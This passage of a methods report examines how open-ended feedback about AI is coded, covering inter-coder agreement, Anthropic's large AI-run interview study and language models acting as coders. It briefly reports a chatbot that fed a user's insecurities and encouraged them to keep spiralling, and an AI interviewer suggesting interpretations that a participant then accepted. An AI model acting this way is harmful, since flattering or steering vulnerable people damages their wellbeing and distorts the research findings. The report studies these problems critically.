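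Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured agreement twice in *From Fixed to Flexible*, with mixed results. They asked 60 people to talk to a chatbot about a stressful deadline, a nightmare and a difficult team project, and let them adjust its personality with eight sliders. Participants then answered open questions, usually in one or two sentences. Two authors coded the answers in two groups, one for comments about the chatbot's traits and one for comments about the overall experience, and aimed for a kappa of at least 0.60.

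In the first round, kappa was 0.68 for traits and 0.71 for overall experience. The team reviewed the disagreements and revised the codebook by clarifying definitions, adding rules about which code takes precedence, replacing ambiguous codes and removing codes with too little support. They also excluded unclear and off-topic comments. In the second round, kappa rose to 0.82 for traits but fell to 0.61 for overall experience.

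A team hopes for a rise like this after clarifying its definitions. The fall could have several causes. The new rules may have been harder to apply to general comments about the experience. Removing codes and comments also changes how common the remaining codes are, which can change kappa even if the coders are as consistent as before. The fall may also be noise. If the interval around each figure was nearly as wide as the one for the privacy example, a fall of 0.10 means very little.

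Jayasiriwardene and colleagues call their second round "post-consensus", but their description doesn't make clear whether the coders returned to responses they had already discussed or coded new ones after agreeing on the codebook. The 0.82 is a proper test of the revision only if the responses were new. Otherwise, it partly measures how well the coders remembered the discussion. *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding*, a guide to the procedure, recommends an audit trail for changes to the codebook. Together with a kappa for each code, such a trail could show whether the revised codes caused the fall.

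Liu, Simion and colleagues (2026) chose not to compute agreement between coders in *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality*. They had asked computer science students for their opinions of feedback that teaching staff and two language models had written on their assignments. Two researchers independently read all the open-ended answers and drafted codes, then met to compare interpretations, refine a shared codebook and discuss disagreements until they reached consensus. In their view, agreement statistics are not appropriate indicators of quality when coders work this way. They relied instead on an audit trail and a deliberate search for cases that contradicted their findings.

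The researchers are right that consensus coding does not produce a meaningful kappa, but they could still have obtained one by each applying the finished codebook separately to some new answers. Whether they needed to depends on what they claim, and they report no percentages for their themes.

They do, however, describe quantities in words. They write that students often criticised feedback from the smaller of the two models as verbose and generic, and elsewhere that students consistently highlighted the concise and actionable nature of AI feedback. Both statements may be true of different students or models, but without counts a reader cannot tell which opinion was more common. "Often" and "consistently" are less exact than percentages, but they still depend on someone having sorted the answers in a way that another person would recognise.

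### Should researchers measure agreement at all?

Most qualitative papers in human–computer interaction do not report a measure of agreement between coders. McDonald and colleagues examined papers from two of the field's main conferences between 2016 and 2018. Of the 251 that described how they analysed their data, 32 reported an agreement measure. Seventeen of these used Cohen's kappa, three used Krippendorff's alpha, and six gave only a simple percentage. Among the 15 papers that used free-text survey answers, two reported agreement.

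Supporters of measuring agreement say it shows whether a codebook works for people who didn't write it. If only its writers can apply it, nobody else can check their results or use the same codes on next year's feedback. O'Connor and Joffe, in *Intercoder Reliability in Qualitative Research* (2020), accept that the practice is controversial but argue that it can make an analysis more systematic and easier to communicate. *Process guidelines for establishing Intercoder Reliability in qualitative studies* draws on an HIV prevention trial for young women in South Africa, in which researchers collected qualitative data over several rounds. In a project like that, researchers could easily mistake a change in how the coders apply a definition for a change in what the women think.

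Braun and Clarke argue that not every thematic analysis should have to meet this standard. They begin *One size fits all?* with an anonymous reviewer who told them to explain how they had tried to avoid bias in their analysis. They call demonstrating coding reliability "illogical, incoherent and ultimately meaningless" in reflexive thematic analysis, which relies on the researcher's subjectivity.

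Ho and his colleagues studied the experiences of foreign domestic helpers in Hong Kong. To consider what the women might have left unsaid, Ho drew on his own experience of hiring domestic helpers and working as a junior nurse, and asked himself how he would feel in the situations they described. A second coder with a different history would probably notice other things, and both could say something true. A low kappa would not show that either was wrong, and training them until kappa rose might only teach them to ignore what made their readings interesting.

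This is a good argument against using kappa to judge such work, but the work still needs some other check. An employer who imagines how a domestic helper feels, for instance, may get it badly wrong. McDonald and colleagues list several alternatives to agreement scores, including asking participants whether they recognise the account and comparing it with other evidence. They also warn that agreement can do harm. If one coder reads "don't talk down to me" as a complaint about how chatbots treat people with imperfect English, and the rest of the team reads it as a complaint about tone, pushing for consensus may remove the more perceptive reading.

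McDonald and colleagues conclude that the method should determine whether to measure agreement. They see little reason to measure it when the codes are only a step towards a theory, when a single researcher has spent years immersed in a community, or when the participants themselves interpret the material. They recommend measuring it when coders divide a dataset between them, apply codes fixed in advance, or want others to be able to repeat the work, and when the findings depend on counts.

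Their guidelines also say that coding is sometimes too easy to need a second coder, and that yes-or-no codes probably require only one. The second claim is doubtful. All 14 of Zafar and Yousaf's codes were yes-or-no codes, and their kappas ranged from 0.45 to 1. A yes-or-no code can still require judgement. Deciding whether a student thinks a computer misread her intentions is harder than checking whether a paper mentions Cohen's kappa, which only requires finding a name.

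Braun and Clarke argue that the more a reading depends on interpretation, the less sense it makes to ask whether a second person would produce it. McDonald and colleagues, however, write that when there are several coders, more interpretation may make it more important to measure agreement. *The use of intercoder reliability in qualitative interview data analysis*, a review of science-education journals, raises the question of whether researchers who read the same transcript should find the same codes or produce different accounts. The answer depends on whether the coder's decision is the reported result, as in a count, or a step in an argument that readers can judge from the quotations.

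The debate remains unsettled. In *Performing Rigor*, McDonald and Seberger (2026) examined 919 publications that cite the 2019 guidelines and found a recurring tension between interpretive commitments and expectations about coding, agreement and validation. They criticise "pseudo-quantitative coding practices" and want researchers to explain how they reached their understanding of the material. Their criticism applies to teams that add a kappa to an interpretive essay to satisfy reviewers, and also to teams that use the language of interpretation to avoid checking their counts.

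### When a study reports percentages

A study that goes on to report percentages cannot rely on Braun and Clarke's argument. They use a colleague's joking term, "confused q", for research that mixes the values of interpretive work and measurement without noticing that they conflict. In psychology, Conry-Murray, Waltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Validity and Transparency in Quantifying Open-Ended Data*, found that researchers who turn open-ended material into numbers vary a great deal in what they report about their methods.

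In the codebook approach, a team divides up the data and usually does not measure agreement. This may be good enough for a descriptive summary of what people raised, but it is risky when the team compares groups. If one person codes the answers of younger respondents and another codes those of older ones, any difference between the age groups may be a difference between the coders. Shuffling the responses before dividing them would remove most of this risk, and having two people code the same sample would show how much the coders differ.

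Braun and Clarke's objection still partly applies to studies that count, because high agreement doesn't guarantee that the coding is correct. A team can raise kappa by writing narrower rules, such as applying the code *sources* only when a response contains the word "source", "link" or "citation". Any two people could follow this rule and agree almost perfectly, but they would miss the respondent who wrote "show me where you got that", and the percentage they reported for the code would be consistently too low.

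A good kappa also doesn't guarantee that two coders will report similar percentages. In the privacy example, the coders' disagreements nearly cancelled out. Coder A found privacy in 12.0% of the responses and Coder B in 11.3%, although they often coded different responses as mentioning it. If all 15 disagreements had gone the same way, because Coder A reads privacy into vague remarks about trust and Coder B never does, both would say yes to 10 responses and Coder A alone would say yes to 15 more. Raw agreement would still be 90%, and kappa would rise slightly to 0.53. But Coder A would report that 16.7% of respondents want privacy, and Coder B would report 6.7%.

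A paper that reports percentages should publish each coder's percentage for every code, along with kappa and the number of double-coded responses. Readers can sometimes reconstruct these figures, but few will want to. In Zafar and Yousaf's study, the published scores imply that each assistant found a request for a faster system or a better interface in four students' answers, or 9.3% of the group. After an author settled the disputes, the final figure was higher, at 11.6%.

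## Interviews and group discussions

An interviewer can ask what an unclear answer means, while a researcher reading short survey answers usually cannot. In *Interview with Claude* (2025), a visual effects artist published a transcript of a conversation with an AI interviewer built by Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. The interviewer asked about a time when AI had felt like a step towards the future the artist wanted. The artist described remembering on a plane that a rendering job hadn't been started, and connecting remotely to a workstation to start it. The story did not mention AI, so the interviewer asked what part AI had played. The artist had forgotten to explain that commands are hard to enter on a phone, so Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had found the right file and started the job.

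An interviewer can ask a follow-up question when an answer is unclear, whereas a coder with only the first answer would have to guess or leave it uncoded. Follow-up questions can also show what it means when someone doesn't mention a topic. If someone wants help with planning and says nothing about privacy, an interviewer can ask whether privacy matters to her. But her reply is a prompted mention, and a count that mixes prompted and volunteered mentions no longer measures what was already on people's minds.

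Interviewers also influence answers when they choose which remark to pursue, rephrase it or sound pleased with it. These influences are called interviewer effects. They vary among the human interviewers in a team, so researchers can look for the differences. A single AI interviewer treats everyone roughly the same way. This makes the interviews easier to compare, but any bias in how it conducts them is likely to affect them all.

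### 80,508 interviews in a week

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, reports what the company believes is the largest qualitative study ever conducted. Anthropic had first tested its interviewer on 1,250 professionals. Then, for one week in December 2025, it invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to take part, and 80,508 people from 159 countries did, in 70 languages.

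The interviewer was a version of Claude that asked a set list of questions and adapted its follow-ups to the answers. Two other participants posted their transcripts, in *anthropic research subject #80,508* and *what the ai*. Nobody has independently verified the three transcripts, but their main questions are nearly identical and come in the same order. The interviewer first asked what people had last used a chatbot for. It then asked what they would choose if they could "wave a magic wand" and have AI help with "anything in your life", followed by one or two questions about the hope behind the wish. About halfway through, it asked when AI had come closer to that vision. After that, it asked whether AI might develop in ways contrary to their vision or values. At the end, it returned to an earlier remark and asked whether they wanted to add anything.

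Anthropic coded the interviews with Claude-based classifiers, which sort text into categories. Each person received one main code for what they wanted from AI and as many codes as applied for what worried them.

The most common hope was professional excellence (18.8%), which meant handing routine tasks to AI and concentrating on more valuable work. Personal transformation was second (13.7%) and ranged from changing habits to companionship. Life management (13.5%), time freedom (11.1%) and financial independence (9.7%) followed. Another 9.4% wanted AI to solve social problems such as disease or poverty. That share might have been higher if the interviewer had not asked people about their own lives.

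Unreliability was the most common worry (26.7%), ahead of jobs and the economy (22.3%), loss of human autonomy (21.9%) and loss of skills or critical thinking from relying on AI (16.3%). Some people worried that AI was too restricted (11.7%) or too agreeable (10.8%). About 11% had no worries.

To judge these percentages, a reader needs to know how often the classifiers agree with human coders. The article reports no such comparison and leaves the details of its methods to a separate appendix. In a general description of the tool, Anthropic says that researchers "validate and interpret the findings", but that is not a measure of agreement. In an appendix to other research, Anthropic tested a sentiment classifier on public datasets and found accuracy ranging from 92.4% on film reviews sorted into two categories to 67.6% on tweets sorted into three. Deciding which of nine hopes matters most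 to someone is presumably harder than deciding whether a tweet is positive, so these figures are weak evidence of how accurately the interviews were classified.

### One code for hopes, several for worries

The percentages for hopes and worries come from different counting rules. The nine hopes add up to 98.9%, and the 1% of people who did not describe a hope account for the rest. The 13 main worries add up to 193.7% because people raised 2.3 worries on average, including some rarer ones outside those 13.

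A woman who wanted more interesting work and free evenings counted towards only one hope, but if she also feared false information and unemployment, she counted towards both worries. The counts therefore don't show that more people worry about unreliability than hope for professional excellence.

The coding rule can also change how worries rank. Anthropic notes that many people raised unreliability alongside other worries rather than as their main one. Worry about jobs and the economy was the strongest predictor of how people felt about AI overall. If the classifier had picked one main worry for each person, jobs might well have come first.

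For hopes, the classifier decided which one came first, though the interviewer could have asked people to decide for themselves.

### Coding one answer or the whole interview

Anthropic ran a second set of classifiers on the same interviews to detect five pairs of benefits and harms. The classifiers counted anyone who discussed a benefit or harm substantively at any point. Several of these overlap with the hopes and worries coded from single questions.

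| Subject | Coded from one question | Coded from the whole interview |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | 26.7% | 37% |
| Jobs | 22.3% (jobs and the economy) | 18% (economic displacement) |
| Loss of skills or critical thinking | 16.3% | 17% |
| Learning | 8.4% (as the main hope) | 33% (as a benefit) |
| Time | 11.1% (free time as the main hope) | 50% (saving time as a benefit) |

Changing the coding moved the 26.7% figure by more than 10 percentage points, while the margin of error for that figure in a random sample of this size would be about 0.3 points.

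The question about worries probably explains part of the increase, since it asked how AI might develop in ways contrary to a person's vision. Someone whose chatbot had invented a citation could easily have mentioned it earlier, when the interviewer asked whether AI had already helped. Most of the 37% had experienced unreliability themselves. The definition also changed, since the second classifier looked for unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions. The published figures do not show how much each change contributed.

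The figure for jobs fell even though Anthropic searched more of the text, which cannot remove anyone if the rules stay the same. The first category also included inequality and stagnant wages, so the narrower definition probably explains much of the fall. The requirement that discussion be substantive and inconsistent coding may also explain some of it. The much higher figures for time and learning in the right-hand column partly reflect the move from counting one main code to counting any substantive mention.

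The posted transcripts contain worries that a classifier would miss if it used only one answer. In *what the ai*, a software developer complained about sycophantic chatbots only when the interviewer asked for final comments. In *anthropic research subject #80,508*, another software developer answered the same request by describing a chatbot that had latched on to their insecurities during a stressful period and encouraged them to keep spiralling. Anthropic says it coded worries from answers to the question about worries. If it used only those answers, neither story counted towards the 10.8% for sycophancy, which may therefore be too low.

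Keeping the full text lets researchers ask new questions later. A month after the first article, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) applied new classifiers to the same interviews to infer people's occupations, career stages and productivity gains. The classifiers could infer a career stage for only about half of the respondents. On productivity, 42% gave no clear indication, and the average rating was 5.1 on a scale from 1 to 7.

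On that scale, 2 meant no change, 1 meant less productive, and 3 to 7 all meant gains, unlike the study's separate scale for speed, where 4 was neutral. A person whom AI had slowed down badly could therefore lower the average by much less than an enthusiast could raise it. Anthropic acknowledges that the interviewer had not asked directly about many of these subjects, that its inferences could be wrong, and that structured surveys should confirm the findings.

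### From productivity to time with family

Anthropic reports that many people began by talking about productivity, then named other priorities when the interviewer asked what their wish would make possible. For example, a wish to automate email became a wish for more time with family. An office worker in Colombia said that AI had made them more efficient, which let them cook with their mother one Tuesday "instead of finishing tasks". Each person had only one main code, so an answer like this could change it from professional excellence to time freedom.

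One reading is that the interview uncovered a deeper want. People rarely want to automate email for its own sake. A developer who knew only the first answer might build a tool that helps people answer more email but leaves them at work just as late. The cooking example is also a specific memory, which the interviewer is unlikely to have suggested. One participant, writing in *anthropic research subject #80,508*, reread their interview three months later and was surprised by how little their thinking had changed.

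The other reading is that the interview prompted these answers. Asking about the "larger hope" behind a wish implies that there is one. "I just hate email" would then be a slightly awkward reply, while nobody needs to defend wanting to see more of their family.

The interviewer also suggested interpretations. The artist in *Interview with Claude* wanted an assistant that would keep a calendar up to date, give reminders and buy groceries. The interviewer proposed that the "deeper goal" was to "free up mental bandwidth" for work that mattered, and asked whether that sounded right. The artist, who had used neither phrase, replied "Yeah." Anthropic's article later describes roughly a third of all hopes as making room for life, with more time, money and "mental bandwidth". The phrase is common enough that this may be a coincidence. Still, coders should work from what participants wrote and ignore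 the interviewer's paraphrases, even when a participant agrees with them.

However, the suggestion may not have changed the artist's code, because a wish for reminders and automatic shopping already fits Anthropic's definition of life management. After agreeing, the artist also brought up ADHD and wanting "genuine help", which the interviewer had not mentioned. The other two authors kept talking about work when asked follow-up questions. One wanted to direct projects like the conductor of an orchestra, and the other wanted to make more independent games. Three people who chose to publish their interviews cannot represent 80,508, but their answers show that the questions allowed someone to keep talking about work.

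Anthropic could find out how often the follow-up changed the code, because the transcripts contain people's answers before and after it. Coding both would replace the article's "many" with a number. Telling the two readings apart would require an experiment in which some people hear the question about a larger hope and others hear only "Can you say more?" If far more people in the first group ended up talking about their families, the wording would be responsible for the difference. Even then, some of them might sincerely want the time but never have thought of asking AI for it. Without such a test, the 11.1% for time freedom is best understood as the share of people who arrived at that hope after questioning.

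### Active users, positive questions and an interested party

The respondents were Claude users who had found AI useful enough to keep using it and who agreed to talk about it. The classifiers rated 67% of them as positive about AI overall. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected a sentence that had attributed this view to 67% of people globally, so that it referred only to interviewees. The large sample does not correct for this selection, because another 80,000 volunteers from the same user base would probably be similarly positive. In a separate survey of Americans, Anthropic found that only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. People who distrust these companies may also be less willing to give one of them an interview.

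The order of the questions may also have affected the results. Anthropic acknowledges that asking about hopes first may have led people to dwell on the positive, and on tensions between their hopes and worries. These tensions are one of its main findings. For example, people who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely to fear becoming dependent on it. Anthropic also suspects that some people put in less effort towards the end.

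In the published figures, 16% of interviewees raised emotional support as a benefit, 12% raised dependence as a harm, and 22% raised at least one of the two. About 6% therefore raised both (16 + 12 − 22). If the two were unrelated, about 2% would have raised both (0.16 × 0.12), so the overlap is about three times what chance would produce. Still, most of the people who valued emotional support, about 10 in 16, did not discuss dependence.

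Anthropic argues that the structure of the interview cannot fully explain the overlap, because the overlap varied from 1.6 to 3.0 times the chance level across the five tensions. This is a good argument against an effect of the same size for every topic, but the interviewer's question could produce an uneven pattern by itself. It asked what would be contrary to each person's own vision. Someone who had just described being comforted by a chatbot would likely think of how that could go wrong, while someone who hoped for a cure for cancer might think of something unrelated. Asking a random half of the participants about their worries first would help show whether the question caused the pattern.

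Regional differences are also hard to interpret. In Sub-Saharan Africa 18% of people voiced no concern, compared with 8% in North America. Anthropic suggests that AI may be less visible at work in poorer regions, and that its users there may be especially keen on new technology. But people might also have written less in some regions, or the classifiers might have missed more worries in some languages. Human coders who read those languages could check a sample of the responses.

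Anthropic also had an interest in the results. Its model, Claude, conducted and coded the interviews, and the company published the findings. Anthropic says it uses the December responses to improve its models and services as well as for research. People may be more polite about a product when they are talking to it, though the artist in *Interview with Claude* told the company to ask itself whose work it considered redundant. Many respondents were critical, and more than a quarter complained of unreliability, but there is no way to tell how much people held back.

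If Claude both conducts the interviews and codes the transcripts, it may make the same mistake twice. For example, if it tends to interpret a vague wish for order as a wish for relief from mental strain, it may do so when it asks follow-up questions and again when it codes the answers. The coding would then appear to confirm the interview. A second model from another company could code the transcripts as a partial check, but it would still be coding conversations shaped by Claude's questions.

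### The Global AI Dialogues

In *Initiating the Global AI Dialogues*, Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues (2025) report on discussions they held in Nigeria, Japan and Germany in July and August 2024. They wanted to hear from laypeople, who have little say in policy debates about generative AI but have to adapt to it. Each discussion lasted either six hours or three and a half. The University of Tokyo (2024) reports that about 60 people attended the Tokyo workshop, which covered generative AI, facial recognition and systems for responding to child abuse. The wider series also included discussions in India, Mexico and Bolivia, and involved 284 people in total.

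Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that, in discussions, Nigerian participants took "accessible" AI in education to mean output quality, while German and Japanese participants took it to mean personalisation. A researcher who used a single code for accessibility would have reported that the countries agreed, and a developer who acted on that report would still not know what to build. Better output might mean correcting mistakes in a maths explanation, while personalisation might mean explaining the same problem differently to a child who has fallen behind, and a model could do either without the other.

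In a group discussion, people can notice for themselves that they mean different things by the same word. If one participant says that a tutor must be accessible and another asks, "Accessible how?", the first has to explain. An AI interviewer can ask the same question, but it has to recognise that the word is ambiguous, and the respondent never hears what anyone else means by it. People in a group can also object to each other's proposals and change their minds. Anthropic's respondents described what they wanted for themselves and did not have to reconcile it with what others wanted.

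In a group discussion, a confident speaker can influence how everyone else discusses a topic, and people who disagree may keep quiet. The organisers choose the topics and guide the discussion, so they can influence it as much as an interviewer can. Support for an idea is also hard to count. If one person in a group of six praises personalised lessons and the others nod, a coder might record one supporter or six. Even if all six speak, they have heard each other, so their answers are not independent.

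The workshops cannot show that Nigerians in general think of output quality when they hear the word "accessibility", because a different group in the same country, or a different moderator, might have taken the conversation in another direction. They do show that people who agree on the word can want different things, since a few clear cases are enough to establish that.

A mass interview study could measure how common each meaning is if each has its own code. Learning was the main hope of 8.4% of Anthropic's respondents, or about 6,800 people. Coders could sort their answers into requests for better explanations and requests for lessons that suit the individual. They would probably need a third code for cost, because respondents in low- and middle-income countries often hoped AI would make a good education depend less on money, and some mentioned the price of private tutors.

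## Language models as coders

A language model can code thousands of short survey answers in a few hours. Researchers give models three different jobs: applying a codebook that people have written, inventing the codes, and interpreting what the coded answers mean together. Success at one is little evidence of success at another. For the first job, people can code the same answers to provide an approximate standard for judging the model's codes. The other two jobs have no such standard, because two good researchers might write different codes for the same answers and defend different interpretations of them.

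### Applying a codebook that people wrote

In *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025), von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues tested three models on answers from members of a German panel survey about why they take part. Respondents wrote up to three reasons on separate lines, so an answer usually contained one idea. Two survey researchers had already sorted 5,072 of these answers into 22 categories, such as interest, incentive and helping science. Their kappa was 0.91, and a more senior expert settled their disagreements.

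The team tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and two models that researchers can run on their own computers, Meta's Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo. Each model had to assign every answer to exactly one category. The team gave the models only the category names, then names with definitions, then one example answer for each category. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 4,048 of the human-coded answers and tested it on the other 1,024.

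| Model and method | Same category as the human coders | Kappa with the human codes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, names only | 55% | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.2, with examples | 74% | 0.68 |
| Mistral NeMo, names only | 60% | 0.53 |
| Mistral NeMo, with examples | 77% | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o, names only | 81% | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, with examples | 80% | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 95% | 0.94 |

Two categories, incentive and interest, made up 60% of the answers, so a model could match the human coders most of the time and still fail on nearly everything else. For this reason, von der Heyde and colleagues preferred a measure called macro F1. For each category, precision is the share of the model's assignments that were right, and recall is the share of the answers people put there that the model also put there. F1 combines the two:

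F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the categories, with rare categories counting as much as common ones. GPT-4o scored 0.71 with examples and 0.87 after fine-tuning, and the researchers were satisfied only with the fine-tuned result. Another team had trained an older type of classifier on answers to the same question, and its median F1 across the categories was 0.83. The best result from prompting alone was 0.72.

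Fine-tuning worked well, but it required over 4,000 human-coded answers, more than twice as many as the whole PRISM survey contains. A team with 1,500 instructions could code all of them by hand and still have too little training data. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may well need less fine-tuning. But feedback about chatbots is probably harder to code than these answers, because one response often contains several wishes, each with its own valence and sometimes an exception.

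### Where the errors fell

With examples in the prompt, GPT-4o differed from the human coders on 1,029 answers, according to the published tables of errors. In 284 cases, the human coders had used the category "no reason", which covers replies like "don't know" and "???", and the model assigned no category. In another 250, the model chose "no reason" for answers that the human coders had coded as "incentive". These two errors account for more than half of the disagreements, and fine-tuning almost eliminated both.

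GPT-4o also put answers into specific categories where they didn't belong, an error that matters more to anyone who wants to count opinions. Human coders had put 255 answers in the category "other" because the answers fitted nowhere else. GPT-4o put 29 of these in "other" and 221 in more specific categories, including 33 in "learning". The human coders had found only 34 answers about learning in the whole dataset. The model found 28 of those but used the category 71 times altogether. This doubled the count, although the model wrongly applied the category to fewer than 1% of the answers that weren't about learning.

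In this report, a "generous" or "liberal" coder is one who applies codes too readily. Other models also do this. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale had a person and a model each code all 1,500 PRISM instructions, and a second person coded a sample. On that sample, the model agreed with the first person about as well as the second person did (kappas of 0.55 and 0.49), and nine of the model's ten most frequent values were also in the first person's top ten. But the model assigned codes more liberally, so its counts were systematically higher. Either set of codes would therefore work for a rough ranking, but they are not interchangeable for estimating how many people asked for something.

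### How a generous coder changes the percentages

Sensitivity and specificity describe a coder's errors on a yes-or-no code. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of responses with the trait that the coder marks as having it. Specificity is the share of responses without the trait that the coder leaves unmarked.

Suppose 5% of 1,500 respondents, or 75 people, ask for privacy, and a model codes all the responses with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. It correctly codes 60 of the 75 as asking for privacy, but it also wrongly codes 5% of the other 1,425 responses, or about 71, the same way. The total is about 131, which gives an estimate of 8.75% instead of 5%, and more than half of the people counted did not ask for privacy.

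In general,

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

If half of the respondents ask for a trait, the measured rate would be 42.5%, because the model now misses more people than it wrongly adds. With these error rates, the measured rate is too high for every code with a true rate below 20% and too low for every code above that, so common and rare wishes look closer in frequency than they are. Differences between groups also shrink. If 5% of younger people and 10% of older people ask for privacy, the measured rates are 8.75% and 12.5%, so the request appears only about 1.4 times as common among older people instead of twice as common.

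Rearranging the equation gives a correction, which epidemiologists also use for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the privacy code this is (0.0875 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0375 / 0.75, or 5%.

To use the correction, a team needs to know the model's sensitivity and specificity, so a person codes a sample of responses without seeing the model's codes. The correction assumes that the model makes errors at the same rates in that sample as in the rest of the data. This is reasonable if the sample is random. A sample of clear, well-written answers would make the model look more accurate than it is, and the team would correct too little. The same assumption applies to each group in a comparison. If a model misses more requests from people who write imperfect English, using a single pair of error rates for everyone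 will give a wrong estimate for that group.

The formula also assumes that the human codes are correct. When two people agree as poorly as the PRISM coders did, the corrected figure estimates what one of them would have reported after reading everything. That may still be useful, but a sample coded by someone else could have led to a different figure.

Small samples are also a problem. A random sample of 150 responses would contain only seven or eight requests for privacy, too few to estimate sensitivity reliably. The estimate of specificity would be uncertain by about plus or minus 3.6 percentage points, and for a rare code, small errors in specificity can greatly change the estimated rate. The formula would give a true rate of 2.4% if the team used a specificity of 0.93, and 7.5% if it used 0.97. Any value below 0.9125 would give a negative rate, which is impossible.

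### Combining human and model codes

Statisticians have developed other ways of combining a small human-coded sample with a model's codes for the whole dataset, including prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning. The simplest version adjusts the model's figure for the whole dataset by the average difference between the human's and the model's codes in the sample. Suppose the model codes 8.75% of all comments as requests for privacy. In a random sample of 150 comments, it applies that code to 13 and a person applies it to eight. The difference of five in 150 is 3.3 percentage points, so the adjusted estimate is about 5.4%.

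These methods don't require the team to estimate sensitivity and specificity separately, and the model's errors can follow any pattern, as long as the team selected the sample at random or at least with known probabilities. The methods also provide a confidence interval that accounts for the model's mistakes, and researchers can use them to compare groups as well as to estimate a single percentage.

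Combining model codes with human codes does not always save much work. With the error rates in the privacy example, the simple adjustment would give a slightly wider interval than using only the 150 human codes, because the model's false positives add noise. For a trait that half of the respondents mention, the interval would instead be nearly a third narrower. Later versions of prediction-powered inference give the model's codes less weight when they are noisy. In the privacy example, with the best possible weight, the model's codes for a large dataset would add about as much precision as hand-coding another 75 responses.

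### When models agree with each other

Hand-coding responses for comparison is slow, and using other models is much quicker. *To Copilot and Beyond* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) used three models to analyse a survey of 860 Microsoft developers about where they did and did not want AI to help with their work. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each proposed themes independently, and GPT-5.2 merged the lists. Two researchers then read every proposed theme and the responses cited for it, and split, merged, added or removed themes until they agreed on a codebook.

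All three models coded every response with this codebook, and a theme counted if at least two of them assigned it. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 across the themes, with a mean of 0.94.

The models received each developer's answers to both questions, which helped with short replies. One developer wanted AI to help with "Everything", but their answer to the other question made an exception for communicating with coworkers. It also helped that the models could flag a response as unusable, for example because someone had typed it in the wrong box. About 11% of responses had such problems.

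An alpha of 0.94 is well above Krippendorff's usual minimum of 0.800, partly because the team refined, merged or dropped themes that fell below its threshold. The more serious limitation is that it measures agreement only among models, not with human coders. Two researchers spot-checked the codes against the reasons the models gave, which can expose obvious mistakes but does not measure sensitivity or specificity.

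Models could agree and all be wrong. Suppose three models code responses from 1,000 people, 100 of whom want privacy. Fifty use the word, and the other fifty write things like "what I tell it stays between us". If all three models code only the first fifty as wanting privacy, they agree on every response and alpha is 1, but each model's estimate is 5% when the true figure is 10%. Requiring two votes out of three does not help, because a vote corrects only the mistakes that one model makes alone.

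Different models can make the same mistakes because their developers train them on much of the same public text and refine them with similar methods. In a study like this one, the models also receive the same codebook and instructions. Choudhuri and colleagues chose models from three companies because models from the same family can share errors. This is better than using three versions of one model, but it cannot remove the similarities between families.

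Running one model twice is an even weaker check, because the model can repeat the same mistakes. In the German study, Mistral NeMo produced identical codes in both runs, but it matched the human coders on only 60% of answers when given just the category names.

Human coders can share errors too, and a model fine-tuned on their codes may learn to repeat them. But comparing a model's codes with a careful person's can still reveal mistakes that models have in common. That person can use disagreement between models to find difficult responses, but should also read some on which the models agree, because shared errors would appear there.

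### Inventing the codes

When a model invents the codes, nobody can calculate how often it is right. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale tried having a model build a codebook for the PRISM answers with no human help before they settled on a list of human values. The model received the answers one after another and had tools for adding to and editing its codebook. The codes were useful and coherent at first, but as more answers came in, some became too broad and others duplicated each other, and the model rarely corrected these problems.

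They suggest a possible link to the way language models deteriorate when trained on their own output. The comparison is loose, because nobody was retraining this model. A simpler explanation may be that, with each new answer, the coder is tempted to stretch an existing code or add one that is almost the same. People make both mistakes too. The account is brief and omits how many answers the model had coded before the problems began, but it gives a reason not to judge such a codebook by its first codes.

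*Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (Martinez Montes, Feldt and colleagues, 2025) had more encouraging results. It used 15 interviews about software engineers' well-being, which two researchers had coded for an earlier project. Four experienced evaluators read 24 passages from the interviews. For each passage, they saw the human codes and a model's codes side by side, without knowing which was which, and chose the set that better captured the meaning and addressed the research question.

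In one passage, an engineer said of the company's efforts to promote diversity, "They don't. If they do, it's invisible to me." One coder labelled this "Perception on diversity, equity and inclusion" and the other "Not perceiving DEI initiatives". The first label gives only the topic, while the second also includes the engineer's view.

The evaluators chose the model's codes 58 times out of 95, or 61%. One evaluator, who declined to judge the last passage because neither set seemed relevant, chose the model's codes in 20 of 23 cases. The other three chose them in 38 of 72, or 53%, which is close to chance. A majority preferred the model's codes for 12 passages and the human codes for six, and the evaluators split evenly on the other six. The study is reasonable evidence that a model's codes can compete with those of experienced researchers on short passages, but it does not establish that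 they are better.

Martinez Montes and colleagues suspect that polish explains part of the preference. The model's labels were concise and consistent, while the human ones were often longer and sometimes redundant. The prompt had also gone through eight versions, and the final one included the description of excellent codes from the researchers' scoring guide, whereas the human coders had followed Braun and Clarke's guidelines. Side-by-side comparison also does not test whether someone can apply a label to hundreds of other responses, which matters more for a codebook than how well the label reads.

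In a second round, the evaluators used the scoring guide to rate 24 new sets of codes, all from a model, from 1 to 4. The highest average, 3.21, was for the model's explanations of why it had selected a passage. The evaluators warned that a persuasive explanation could make a weak code look better than it was. The lowest average, 2.59, was for balancing surface meaning with deeper meaning. Most of the codes stayed close to what the engineers had literally said, but the prompt had asked for this kind of coding, called "semantic" coding, so the low score partly reflects the instructions.

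### Themes from a sparse autoencoder

For *In your own words*, Wang, Saperstein and Pierson (2026) asked 1,004 people in the United States to describe their race, gender and sexual orientation in at least two or three sentences each. Their method finds themes by learning from all the answers to a question together, so it does not depend on a codebook that grows with every new answer. They carried out the following steps separately for each topic.

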